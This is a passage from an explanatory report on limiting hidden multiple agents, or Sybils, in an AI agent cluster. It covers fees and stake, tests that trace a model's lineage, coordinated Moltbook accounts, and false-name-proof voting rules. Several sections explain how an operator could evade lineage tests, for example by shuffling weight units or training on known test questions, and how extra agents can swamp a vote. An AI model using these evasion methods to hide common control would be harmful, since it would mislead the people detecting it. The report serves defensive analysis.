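Charging operators for their agents avoids the need for iris scans or passports. Operators do not get a *fee* back, but they do get a *deposit* back unless they break a rule. Under *proof of stake*, a participant's reward or influence depends on how much money it locks up.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, model what a price does. Suppose the cluster divides a reward R equally among all registered agents. A company with x agents, when everyone else together has y, and each agent costs c, receives

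U(x, y) = Rx/(x + y) − cx.

If agents are free, adding another always increases a company's earnings. In the paper's example, the reward is R = 10, each agent costs c = 0.1, and others run y = 3 agents. One agent earns the company 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and two earn 10 × 2/5 − 0.2 = 3.8, so the cost is too low to deter anyone from running a second agent. The company earns the most, about 6.8, with fourteen agents.

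The others will then do the same. With n companies, each ends up with about R(n − 1)/(cn²) agents, which is 18 or 19 in a group of four. A low price therefore leads the four companies to spend about 7.5 of the 10 on agents, compared with 0.4 if they had one agent each, and each still receives a quarter of the reward.

To deter a company from adding a second agent, the fee per agent, c, has to exceed the income that agent would add. When y = 3, the second agent raises the company's income from 2.5 to 4, so c must be above 1.5. Honest companies pay the fee too, and it takes more than 60% of their 2.5. For n companies with one agent each, the same calculation gives a minimum fee of (n − 1)/(n + 1) of an honest company's share, which is 92% when there are 24 companies.

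A deposit is easier on honest participants than a fee, because they lose only the use of their money for a while. But it deters cheating only if somebody can detect the surplus agents. If the chance of detection is one in ten, a deposit has to be 15, which is more than the whole reward, to have the same expected cost to a cheater as a fee of 1.5.

Proof of stake removes the reason to split into several names. If the cluster divides the reward in proportion to the money locked up, A receives the same amount whether it locks up $100,000 under one name or $5,000 under each of twenty names. But it receives ten times as much as a company that can lock up only $10,000. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna list this as a drawback and add that participants may borrow to lock up more. Votes weighted by stake also favor participants with more money.

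Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also examine a rule that uses no price and instead shrinks the reward as more agents appear. Each of n agents receives R/2ⁿ⁻¹, where R is the full reward. Every new agent halves the payment to each, so a company that registers two gets the same total as it would have got with one. They prove that no rule of this type wastes less of the reward, but four agents still share only half of it, and 24 share less than a hundred-thousandth. A hostile company could also sharply reduce everyone's payment by registering a few more agents at its own expense.

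### Why one price doesn't fit rich and poor

So far every company has valued the reward equally. Suppose instead that the cluster divides its spare machine time among the five companies' agents, and that all of that time would be worth $90,000 to A but only $15,000 to E. With one agent each, every company gets a fifth. A second agent would raise A's share to a third, a gain worth $12,000 to A, so the fee per agent must be more than $12,000 to deter A from adding one. E's fifth is worth only $3,000, so E would leave rather than pay the fee.

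In this model, a fee can deter A and still admit E only if E values the time at least two-thirds as much as A does. This minimum fraction is y/(y + 2), where y is the number of other agents, so in a large group E must value the time almost as much as A does. A small company may value the time as much as A does but not have the cash. Adler and colleagues object to paid subscriptions as a defence against bots for similar reasons. Subscriptions burden people with low incomes the most, and they don't stop abuse that is profitable enough.

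*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes that a service admit only visitors that use a language model to interpret information, choose an action or write a response. Each use takes computation, which would keep out simple automated scripts and might protect a website from floods of requests. But all twenty of A's agents run on language models, so all of them would pass, and A can afford the computation more easily than E can.

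AgentKit works alongside x402, a system for small automatic payments that had handled more than 100 million transactions by March 2026. U.Today notes that such payments leave a public trail but also don't show how many people are behind a group of agents. A World Foundation engineer told DefiLlama, in *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, that agents able to pay can easily monopolise scarce goods such as tickets. He has a product to sell, but the arithmetic above supports his claim.

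### Choosing between them

| Limit | What it equalises | What it reveals | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota per person | Agents per human being | That a person is behind the agent, and possibly which agents share one | Issuers, to enrol each person once, and holders, not to rent out their credentials |
| Fee | The price of an agent | A payment, sometimes in public | Whoever sets and collects the fee |
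| Deposit | The money at risk per agent | A payment and any penalty | Whoever decides that someone broke a rule |
| Stake | Reward or influence per dollar | How much each participant has locked up | Whoever runs the system that holds the money |

A quota of one agent per person works like a limit by cost, because it tries to make the first identity free and a second infinitely expensive. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna point out that those prices give the same result as one identity per player. Once people rent out their credentials, a second identity costs whatever the rent is, and they expect the price of bought identities to follow supply and demand. The quota still has an advantage over a flat fee, because honest people pay nothing and only cheats pay rent. But the first agent can be free only if someone can tell which agent is a person's first, so the cluster would have to trust whoever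 issues the credentials.

Some services could limit agents by both person and cost. AgentKit lets a website ask for payment, proof that a human is behind the agent, or both. According to Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, a vendor's blog post, it can also give each person three free uses before charging, no matter how many agents that person has.

For a public ballot with little money at stake, a personhood credential with one vote per person is better than a fee, because even a fee too low to stop a determined buyer would drive away voters. The five companies need neither a credential nor a fee for their own votes, because they know one another and can list five voters. They could charge A for the computing that its other nineteen agents use, as long as paying doesn't give A more votes.

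## Tracing common origin and hidden common control

Company A's nineteen unregistered agents may join the debate under invented names, and the company may also hold votes through rented credentials if the cluster is public. Nobody will admit to controlling these agents, so the other companies have to infer who does from the models the agents run on, what they write and when they write it.

An agent's *lineage* is the models and agents it descends from. A model descends from another if its developer started with the other's weights and changed them, for example by *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of examples), merging it with another model or removing layers. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model to imitate an older one's answers without copying any weights, so the two are less closely related. A running agent descends from another if the other agent started it,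 or if it is a copy of the other agent, including its instructions and memory.

A model's ancestry leaves traces in its weights and answers, so outsiders can test for it. Tracing which running agent came from which relies mostly on records, such as declared delegation chains and the hosting firm's logs. Memories can also reveal a copy. If two agents in the debate both quote a private message that only B's agent received, one is probably a copy of the other or can read its memory. But an operator can delete those memories before starting the copy.

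Neither kind of lineage shows who decides how an agent votes. Suppose A divides its twenty agents equally among five models, and B, C, D and E each have one agent, all running on the same one of those models. The 24 agents form 276 pairs, and A controls both agents in 190 of them. A search for pairs that run on the same model would find 52. It would miss 160 of A's pairs and wrongly link 22 pairs of agents that belong to different companies. Descent between agents is also an unreliable guide to who controls them. A could set up its twenty agents from scratch, so that none descends from another. It could also sell B a copy of one of its agents, which B would then control.

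Tests of model descent can still show that an operator lied about which model an agent runs, and they can identify agents likely to make the same mistakes.

### Comparing the weights

The strongest tests compare the weights directly. Training normally starts from random weights, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. Swapping the 5th unit with the 900th, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. There is no reason for similar units to be in the same positions in two separately trained models, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

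Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then compare their positions. If the 1st unit matches the 1st, the 2nd matches the 2nd and so on, one model almost certainly descends from the other or both share an ancestor. If the models are unrelated, the matches are in random order, so the researchers can calculate the *p-value*, the probability that unrelated models would produce a correlation between positions at least as strong as the one observed.

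They tried this on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the developer Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

This test can still work after very long further training, but a developer can defeat it by shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort and doesn't affect the answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first realigns the units of the two models. It still worked after shuffling and even after the retraining of whole layers, though it no longer gives exact p-values. Both tests classify a distilled model as unrelated to the model it imitates, because its weights started from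 their own random values.

### Questioning a model from outside

The companies will rarely have the weights of a rival's agent, so they may have to rely on its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short, random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent. They measure how often both produce the same next token:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / (number of prompts).

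No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated models, called controls. They infer descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons. With 1,000 prompts, for example, the gap between 50% agreement with the parent and at most 35% with any control would be far larger than chance could explain.

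They tested more than 600 models, usually without specifying a suspected parent. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parent–child pairs the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all real pairs. With more prompts, it found more real pairs but also reported more false ones, because it began to detect slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the reported pairs were real in one collection of models, and fewer than 10% were real in a more varied one.

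Two medical models can give similar answers just because both specialise in medicine, which would produce a false match. Missed matches happen when a developer fine-tunes a model so heavily, on large and varied data, that it barely resembles its parent. Nikolić and colleagues expect this to be uncommon because it costs nearly as much as training a new model. The largest models they used had 4 billion parameters, so error rates may differ for the much larger models behind many agents.

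A newer test for common origin looks for mistakes that two models share. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public collection. They keep 40 that the source model answers wrongly, with confidence, and in the same way when the options are reordered, preferring questions on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. They then count how often the suspect model chooses the source's wrong answers. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the source matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10. With 40 random questions, the scores were 32 and 21, a much less useful difference.

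Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma, the test by Zhang and colleagues, found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. At the same 1% limit, the older test by Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%. The older test did especially badly when the source received plain text and many of the suspects received their questions in a chat format. When every model received plain text, it was slightly better than Stemma at ranking pairs overall, although Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% limit. Error rates therefore depend heavily on how the agent receives its questions, and A can choose the format for its own agents.

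Neither group tested its method against someone trying to evade it. An operator who knew which public questions Stemma draws on could train a model to answer them differently, though a private set of questions would make this harder. Zhang and colleagues say their scores should not be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

### Recognising a model from its writing

A's unregistered agents could refuse to answer any test questions, leaving only what they write in the debate as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a model's training data to trace its origin. Developers usually shuffle this data, and models remember later examples slightly better, so a model keeps a faint record of the random order it was trained in. Only that model and its descendants should carry this record. The title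 refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing shows faintly under later writing.

If the developer can query the suspect model, it can check whether that model assigns higher probability to later training examples than to earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models, and the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases.

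If the developer has only the suspect's writing, it can repeat the last part of training, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in a different order. If the text comes from the original model or a descendant, the original should assign it a higher probability than the retrained versions do. A few hundred tokens, about one long post, can be enough. Another method avoids the retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

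This is the most promising approach for agents that only post messages, but it requires the order of the training data, which perhaps only the developer has. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true descendant, which is a serious problem for tests that compare answers. Even if a developer confirmed that all nineteen mystery agents run on its model, the companies would still have to find out which of its many customers runs them.

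### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Attempts to find common control on Moltbook show how difficult that last step is. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers browsed the site in January 2026 and within minutes found a key in its public code that opened the whole database. The count of about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, comes from that database. Moltbook did not limit how quickly anyone could register agents, so a simple program could have added millions. It also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script.

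The database also contained every agent's secret key, so anyone who found it could post as any agent. Moltbook fixed the last security hole a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Posts from before then are weak evidence about an agent's owner, because somebody else could have written them.

Fewer than 17,000 people may be behind the agents, because one person can own several accounts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined 18,651 X accounts that owned Moltbook agents. Almost 31% had no followers, which suggests that someone created them just to own agents, and nearly 7% had names in a pattern typical of automatic registration.

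The number of agents per owner also varies widely around the average. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents, links one X account to 2,328 agents and no other account to more than four. The gap between four and the average of 88 may exist partly because most registered agents were inactive. Li collected every public post from the site's first two weeks and found only 55,932 agents that had posted. The other registered agents could still have voted in a ballot, even though they left no posts to analyse.

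### Four accounts and a twelve-second gap

Li's main method is meant to separate agents that run on their own from those that a person is prompting. Moltbook's agents typically check the site every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5 and 54.8% had a ratio above 1. Li interprets the low ratios as a sign of autonomy and the high ones as a sign of human influence.

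Li tested this reading against a shutdown that followed the leak. When the site reopened, owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li contradicts this by also writing that the regular agents needed no new login and returned first. The start and end times he gives for the "44-hour" shutdown are almost 68 hours apart. He says he worked under extreme time pressure, relied heavily on AI tools and may have made errors.

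Even if the method works, it doesn't show whether two agents have the same controller. To look for common control, Li examined the four accounts that commented most, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They were 0.02% of users but wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of his data (131,399 of 405,707). On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were shorter than a minute.

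Li argues that unconnected accounts would arrive at random times, while a single script posting from one account after another would leave short gaps like these. He adds that 99.8% of the four accounts' comments with readable times came on 5 February, and that all four favoured new posts with few votes. He concludes that one person controlled them.

One operator is a plausible explanation, but random arrival is the wrong comparison. If four strangers each run a script that comments on new posts as they appear, all four will often reach the same post within seconds. The accounts were also busy, together averaging 82 comments a minute on 5 February. Comparing them with other fast accounts would be more informative. ClaudeOpenBot, for example, left 8,337 comments in about ten hours that day. If it also tended to arrive within seconds of the four, the short gaps would be weak evidence that one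 operator controlled them.

The shared burst of activity is better evidence, but four people could have used the same tool or responded to the same offer of payment. The fact that all four accounts stopped at about the same time is weaker evidence, because Li links the collapse in their activity to action by the platform. The leaked keys are an unlikely explanation, since Moltbook had replaced them before 5 February.

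Li also compared what the accounts wrote, using a score that is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Comments by the same account averaged 0.157 for the four accounts and 0.258 for a sample of ordinary commenters. The suspected bot farm's comments were more varied than the sample's, so a search for repetitive text would have flagged ordinary users instead of these accounts. Li accepts that this result counts against a single operator and writes that it suggests "either multiple operators or a deliberately varied content generation strategy". This is much less certain than his conclusion from the timing.

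The comparison between accounts supports his case better. Comments from different accounts among the four had an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as comments from a single account. If four people had written their own instructions, comments from the same account would probably have been more alike than comments from different accounts. We would expect this result if a single system wrote all the comments and distributed them among four names. But we would see the same result if four customers had bought that system, and those customers might deserve four votes.

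### Other signs of a shared operator

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looks for four signs of common control on Moltbook: identical posts under different names, activity in the same ten-minute periods, names that differ only by a number, and agents that reply to their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign, but only 20 showed three or more.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. The largest case of identical text was a command to create a crypto token, which 136 agents posted 2,411 times. Anyone who wanted the token would presumably have had to use the same wording. Agents with unrelated owners may be active at the same time because they run on the same default schedule. An agent that replies to itself may just be badly configured, and replying to itself doesn't link it to any other agent.

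The results also depend on how the researcher defines a sign. Li grouped agents whose names were the same after he removed numbers and common endings such as "bot" and "ai". This put 31% of agents into groups of three or more, over twice the share that showed any sign in *Agents in the Wild*. Some of his groups probably come from one operator, such as the 167 agents with names based on "coalition_node". But another group contains 125 agents with names based on "Gpt", a name that many unrelated people might choose.

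Evidence of common control is stronger when several unusual signs point to the same accounts. *When Agents Talk* describes two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, that both took part in two spam campaigns on 31 January and produced 7,179 posts between them. One account published 4,999 posts in one minute. 10a Labs concludes that one operator probably controlled both accounts, which is reasonable given their similar names and shared text. Moltbook later required agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but a person or a language model can solve it for them.

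High output and close contact are weaker evidence of common control. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, found that the busiest tenth of Moltbook's authors wrote 78.1% of its posts over 15 days in April and May, and that a handful of authors made most of the claims about AI agents as a group. They point out that these authors may have had prompts or training that favoured such claims. *MoltGraph* records two agents that replied to each other 137 and 123 times. One person may have staged the conversation, or two owners may have told their agents to answer every reply.

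### How often a flag is wrong

A test can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags. Suppose that 1% of all pairs of agents share a controller. A test has 95% *sensitivity*, so it flags 95% of the pairs that share a controller, and 95% *specificity*, so it clears 95% of the pairs that don't. Out of 10,000 pairs, 100 share a controller and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 pairs. Only 95 of the 590 flagged pairs share a controller:

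95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

This percentage depends heavily on how common shared control is among the pairs that the companies test. The same test gives very different results in three groups of agents:

| Group of agents | Pairs that share a controller | Flagged pairs that share a controller |
|---|---|---|
| The five companies, with A running 20 of 24 agents | 69% | 98% |
| A public cluster, with one operator running 100 of 1,000 agents and everyone else running one | 1% | 16% |
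| Moltbook, if each owner had 88 of the 1.5 million agents | 0.006% | 0.1% |

In the Moltbook example, each agent shares its owner with 87 others but also forms pairs with about 1.5 million agents that belong to somebody else. Wrongly flagging 5% of those pairs produces about 75,000 false alarms per agent, compared with at most 87 correct flags. The flags would be more reliable if a few owners had huge numbers of agents.

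Published error rates can be misleading for the same reason. In Stemma's trials, about 13% of the pairs were related, so roughly 93% of the pairs flagged at the 1% limit were related. If only 1% of pairs had been related, about 47% of the flagged pairs would have been.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If two independent tests, each with 95% sensitivity and specificity, both flagged a pair in the public cluster, the probability of a shared controller would rise from 16% to about 78%. But tests of timing and text often err on the same pairs. Two customers of the same hosting firm may have agents that start running at the same minute and write in the same style because neither customer changed the default settings.

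### Removing votes and hearing appeals

If the public cluster cancelled a vote for every flagged pair, about five of every six cancellations would be unjustified. Merging all linked agents into one party would be even worse. An honest agent in a cluster of 1,000 would have false links to about 50 others, each with links of its own, so the whole cluster would almost certainly end up with a single vote. For 95% of flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 unrelated pairs. None of the Moltbook studies comes close to demonstrating that, because the researchers had no list of agents with known controllers to check their results against.

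Groups of agents under common control are easier to detect than pairs. In the public cluster, each of the operator's hundred agents would have links to about 94 of the others, while an honest agent's 50 or so links would be scattered at random. The cluster's managers should therefore look for dense groups and investigate those first. They would still have to rule out a shared hosting firm or default setting, since either could produce a dense group of honest agents.

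A flag is a good reason to ask for records that show, for example, who pays for the agents and who can change their instructions, but not to cancel a vote automatically. The managers can first count the ballots with and without the suspected votes. If the result is the same, they can announce it and investigate afterwards. Otherwise, they should hold the result until they have heard from the people concerned.

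Suppose the managers wrongly merge B's agent with C's because the two posted within seconds of each other all week. Before the result becomes final, B needs to know about the merger and see the evidence for it, including the times and messages. Perhaps both agents were responding to the same automatic notice from the cluster, which B could easily show if it had the times. The managers can give B this information without publishing their exact thresholds, which it is sensible to keep private because operators can change their habits. Li reports that the 12-second pattern disappeared after the first wave and that other accounts appeared with different timing.

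B can't prove that it has no secret agreement with C, so the managers should have to show that common control is likely. B can still provide useful evidence by letting a reviewer see its contracts and access logs in private. Its engineer and C's could also each change their own agent's instructions while the reviewer watched. This would show that two people can direct the two agents, though a hidden third party might still be able to overrule them both.

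If the reviewer rules for B, the managers should restore its vote and recount. If the ruling comes too late for that and B's vote could have changed the outcome, they should hold the ballot again. The reviewer should come from outside the five companies, because A, D and E gain influence when B and C have to share a vote.

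## What happens to voting rules when one operator can add voters

Tracing will miss some of company A's agents and wrongly link some that belong to other companies, so a voting rule that makes extra agents useless would help. Suppose the cluster lets anyone register agents, and A wants a change that B, C, D and E oppose. Those four have one agent each. A has k agents and can start more at almost no cost.

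### Common rules

Under a *simple majority*, A needs more than half of the k + 4 votes, so five agents are enough. A *supermajority* rule only raises the number. If a change needs a share q of the votes, A needs

k ≥ 4q/(1 − q)

agents, which is 12 for a three-quarters majority, 36 for 90% and 396 for 99%. A program can start 396 agents about as easily as 12. A higher threshold also makes it easier for A to block changes that the others want. With one agent per company, B, C, D and E have 80% of the votes and can reach three-quarters without A. If A adds a second agent, their share drops to 67%, and A can block anything.

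Giving *each participant a veto* stops A from forcing changes through, because twenty yes votes from A can't override one no from B. But any stranger who registers one agent can then block every change to the cluster's rules, and so can a company that benefits from the current ones.

Under *stake-weighted voting*, which applies proof of stake to ballots, A gains nothing by splitting its stake among more agents, but it can win with a single agent if it stakes enough. If it locks up $100,000 and the others $10,000 each, that agent has 71% of the votes and wins every simple majority vote. Many decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote through a blockchain, weight votes by how many tokens each member holds. Xia and colleagues cite a study in which the top tenth of DAO voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power. In another study, which covered more than 370 proposals at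 two large DAOs, three to five voters could decide most votes.

*Quadratic voting* is meant to let people show how much they care about a question without letting the most eager or richest voters dominate. Each voter has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on one question costs v² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, while the tenth adds 19, bringing the total to 100. Xia and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions about how voters behave, only quadratic pricing leads to efficient decisions for every distribution of preferences.

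The rising price works only if the system knows which votes belong to the same voter. An operator with 100 credits can buy 10 votes under one name. If it divides the credits equally among m identities, each has 100/m credits and buys √(100/m) votes, which makes

m × √(100/m) = 10√m

votes in total. With 25 identities, each has 4 credits and buys 2 votes, so the same 100 credits buy 50 votes. If the system gives every new identity its own 100 credits, the operator gets 10m votes, or 250. With one budget and 100 identities, the operator pays one credit for each of 100 votes, so the price no longer rises at all. Limiting each company to one budget therefore isn't enough. The system also has to add up a company's votes before it charges for them.

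Computers that run a shared system, such as a blockchain, use *fault-tolerant consensus* to agree on one record even if some of them fail or lie. Classical versions guarantee this only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. A group of five can tolerate one faulty member, so a dishonest A with one agent does no harm. A second agent gives A two of six members, exactly a third, and the guarantee fails. The group may then be unable to agree, or members may end up with different records.

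Xia and colleagues also point out that the classical guarantee assumes honest members produce the same output from the same input, which AI models may not do. The number of correct members then depends on chance even if nobody cheats, and errors shared between models would make the probabilities hard to calculate.

The table shows how many agents A needs to win when the other four companies all vote against it. A tie leaves the rules unchanged. The quadratic rows assume that voters can buy fractions of a vote.

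| Rule | Agents A needs to force a change | Agents A needs to block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 4 |
| Three-quarters majority | 12 | 2 |
| A veto for each participant | No number is enough | 1 |
| Stake-weighted majority, A with 71% of the money | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic voting, 100 credits per company | 17 | 16 |
| Quadratic voting, 100 credits per agent | 5 | 4 |
| Fault-tolerant consensus | Possibly 2 | Possibly 2 |

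### Rules under which extra votes never help

A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by taking part under more than one identity. Suppose there are two options, X and Y, and let P(x, y) be the probability that X wins with x votes against y. A rule is false-name-proof if, whatever votes x and y the other participants cast,

P(x + 1, y) ≥ P(x + s, y + t) for all s ≥ 1 and t ≥ 0,

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. A voter who prefers X then does at least as well with one vote for X as with any larger bundle of votes.

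*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies all such rules that also satisfy *voluntary participation*, meaning that nobody ever does better by not voting, and that treat all voters alike and all options alike. Each of these rules picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If voters disagree, a fair coin decides between the two options.

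With two options, the best such rule picks the option that every voter prefers, if there is one, and otherwise flips a coin. With three options, even a unanimous first choice can lose. Suppose all 24 agents rank X first, Y second and Z third. The rule draws one of the three pairs with equal probability and applies the two-option rule to it, so X wins two-thirds of the time and Y wins the rest. If one agent then reverses its ranking, every pair is decided by a coin flip, and each option wins a third of the time even though the other 23 agents still agree.

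The proof for two options, X and Y, combines two conditions. Voluntary participation means that another vote for X can't reduce its chance of winning, so P(x + 1, y) ≥ P(x, y). False-name-proofness means that someone who has already voted for X can't gain from a second vote, so P(x + 2, y) ≤ P(x + 1, y). Together, they imply that once X has one vote, further votes for it make no difference, and the same is true of Y. X therefore has the same chance of winning at 20 votes to 4 as at 1 to 1, and that chance must be one half because the rule treats both options alike.

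Such rules barely respond to the number of votes because twenty companies that want a change and one company that votes twenty times both produce twenty yes votes. If a rule gives real supporters more influence when there are more of them, one company can get the same influence by adding agents. The rule can therefore use only whether an option has any support at all.

The companies can avoid the coin if they drop the requirement to treat all options alike. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe a related result for voters choosing items from a list. If no voter can gain by using false names or lying about preferences, then under some further conditions there are only two kinds of rule: either one vote is enough to include an item, or one vote is enough to exclude it. The second kind is the veto from the table, which is false-name-proof only because it favours leaving things as they are.

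### When each extra vote costs something

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each voter cast one free vote and charge c for each additional one, where winning is worth 1. If the result is worth $10,000 to a company and an extra agent costs $1,500, c is 0.15. Their best rule for two options gives a unanimous choice the win. In a divided vote with x ≥ y ≥ 1, X wins with probability

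P(x, y) = min{1, 1/2 + c(x − y)}.

An extra vote raises the probability of winning by at most c, so it never gains the voter more than it costs. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other rule meeting the same conditions gives the majority's choice a better chance of winning. With c = 0.15, an option that four of the five companies support wins 95% of the time, and one that three support wins 65%.

The rule flips a weighted coin only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). Such close results are rare in a large electorate, so the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This is far better than the result without costs. When c is 0.5 or more, the rule is the same as an ordinary majority vote.

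AI agents make c very small. If an extra agent costs $1 and the result is worth $10,000, c is 0.0001, and an option needs a lead of 5,000 votes to be certain of winning. Among the five companies, an option with four supporters would win 50.03% of the time. In a vote of 600 to 400, the more popular option would win 52% of the time. The companies could raise c with a fee, but a fee high enough to deter A can exclude E.

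Voters can have different costs, but c must be no higher than the lowest cost. An agent's cost matters relative to what the voter stands to gain, so the participant with the most at stake determines how much of everyone's decision is left to chance.

The rule also fails when voters share the costs. Suppose two companies prefer X, two prefer Y, and c = 0.15. Each option should win half the time. If both supporters of X cast a second vote, X wins 80% of the time. Each supporter pays 0.15 and gains 0.3, because the two extra votes help both of them.

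Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that such groups can't exploit, but it responds much less to the majority. Under it, an option with four supporters out of five wins 77.5% of the time instead of 95%. A larger electorate doesn't solve the problem, because the majority's advantage depends roughly on the ratio of the votes, not on the size of the lead. If c = 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring X, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in a very large electorate, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Any group of companies with a common interest could share costs in this way, and so could A's departments if each pays for its own agents.

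### Protecting the status quo

Another approach is to accept that some voters are fake and try to limit the damage. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) divides everyone on the register into honest voters who vote, honest voters who stay away, and fake voters (Sybils), all of whom vote. Nobody can tell which votes are from Sybils. The Sybils' share of the register is σ, and the absent honest voters' share is μ.

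They want two guarantees. *Safety* means that the present rule, the status quo, changes only if a majority of all honest voters want the change, including those who stayed away. *Liveness* means that the honest voters who do vote can still change the rule if they all agree, even if every Sybil votes against them. (Meir and colleagues also define weaker versions of both.)

Their method adds virtual votes for the status quo. If the cluster adds τ virtual votes for each vote cast, the decision is safe when

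τ ≥ (1 + σ)/(1 − μ) − 1

and live when

τ < 2(1 − σ − μ)/(1 − μ) − 1.

A value of τ can satisfy both conditions only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. If everyone votes, Sybils must therefore make up less than a third of the register. Meir and colleagues prove that no other method can give both guarantees beyond this limit.

Suppose a public cluster has 100 registered agents, of which 10 are Sybils, 20 belong to honest users who don't vote, and 70 belong to honest users who do. Then 3σ + 2μ = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so both guarantees are possible. With 80 votes cast, τ must be at least 0.375, which adds 30 virtual votes against any change. A proposal passes if yes votes exceed no votes by more than 30, so it needs at least 56 of the 80.

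This is just enough for safety. If all 10 Sybils vote yes, the other 46 yes votes come from honest users, and 46 is a majority of the 90 honest users even if everyone who stayed away is opposed. The proposal is also live, because if the 70 honest voters all want it and the Sybils don't, it gets 70 votes against 10 real and 30 virtual ones.

Under this rule, ten Sybils can't impose a change, but they can often block a popular one. When they vote no, a proposal needs yes votes from 56 of the 70 honest voters, or 80%. If 55 vote yes and all 20 absent users would have done the same, the proposal fails even though 75 of the 90 honest users want it.

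The five companies' cluster shows why the limit is one-third. If A's first agent counts as honest and its three extra agents count as Sybils, there are eight votes when everyone votes. Liveness requires a proposal to pass if all five companies vote for it and the three Sybils vote against it, a result of 5 to 3. But the result is also 5 to 3 if the three Sybils and two companies vote for a proposal and the other three companies vote against it, and safety then requires the proposal to fail. The count is the same in both cases, so no rule can meet both requirements.

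With two extra agents, both guarantees are possible if the cluster adds two virtual votes. But A then has a veto, because the four other companies' votes can't outnumber A's three plus the two virtual ones. With nineteen extra agents, Sybils are 79% of the register, far more than any rule of this kind can handle. The companies have to limit registration before virtual votes can help them.

Low turnout is just as much of a problem. Even without Sybils, both guarantees are possible only if more than half of the honest voters take part. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible residents voted. The conditions are easier to meet if the honest users who vote are a random sample of all honest users. The limit then becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means that Sybils must cast less than a third of the votes. The assumption of a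 random sample is doubtful when a proposal affects some users much more than others, since the most affected users are the most likely to vote.

The cluster also has to estimate σ to choose τ. The decision is unsafe if the estimate is too low, and changes are blocked unnecessarily if it is too high. With more than two options, adding virtual votes to the status quo and choosing the option with the most votes can't provide both guarantees once Sybils exceed 20% of the voters. Requiring a supermajority for any change keeps the original limit.

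Virtual votes make sense when keeping the present rule for another month does little harm. They are a poor choice if the present rule gives A most of the night-time slots, because A then only needs its extra agents to block change. They also don't suit questions with no status quo, such as which company should use a new machine first.

Knowing roughly how many real participants there are can help in other kinds of joint decision. *The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* (Afek, Mansour and colleagues, 2019) studies networks whose members calculate a common result from everyone's inputs and reject it if they detect cheating. A suitable procedure can remove the incentive to pose as several members if everyone knows that the network has at least α real members and at most 2α − 1, but no procedure can do so if the network could be any size. Five companies that know there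 are between five and nine participants could use such a procedure, but an open network of agents usually has no known maximum.

### Grouping voters before the count

All of these rules treat each registered agent as a separate voter. The companies could instead decide which agents belong together and count them as a group. This requires more information than the ballots contain, and mistakes harm honest companies that are allies.

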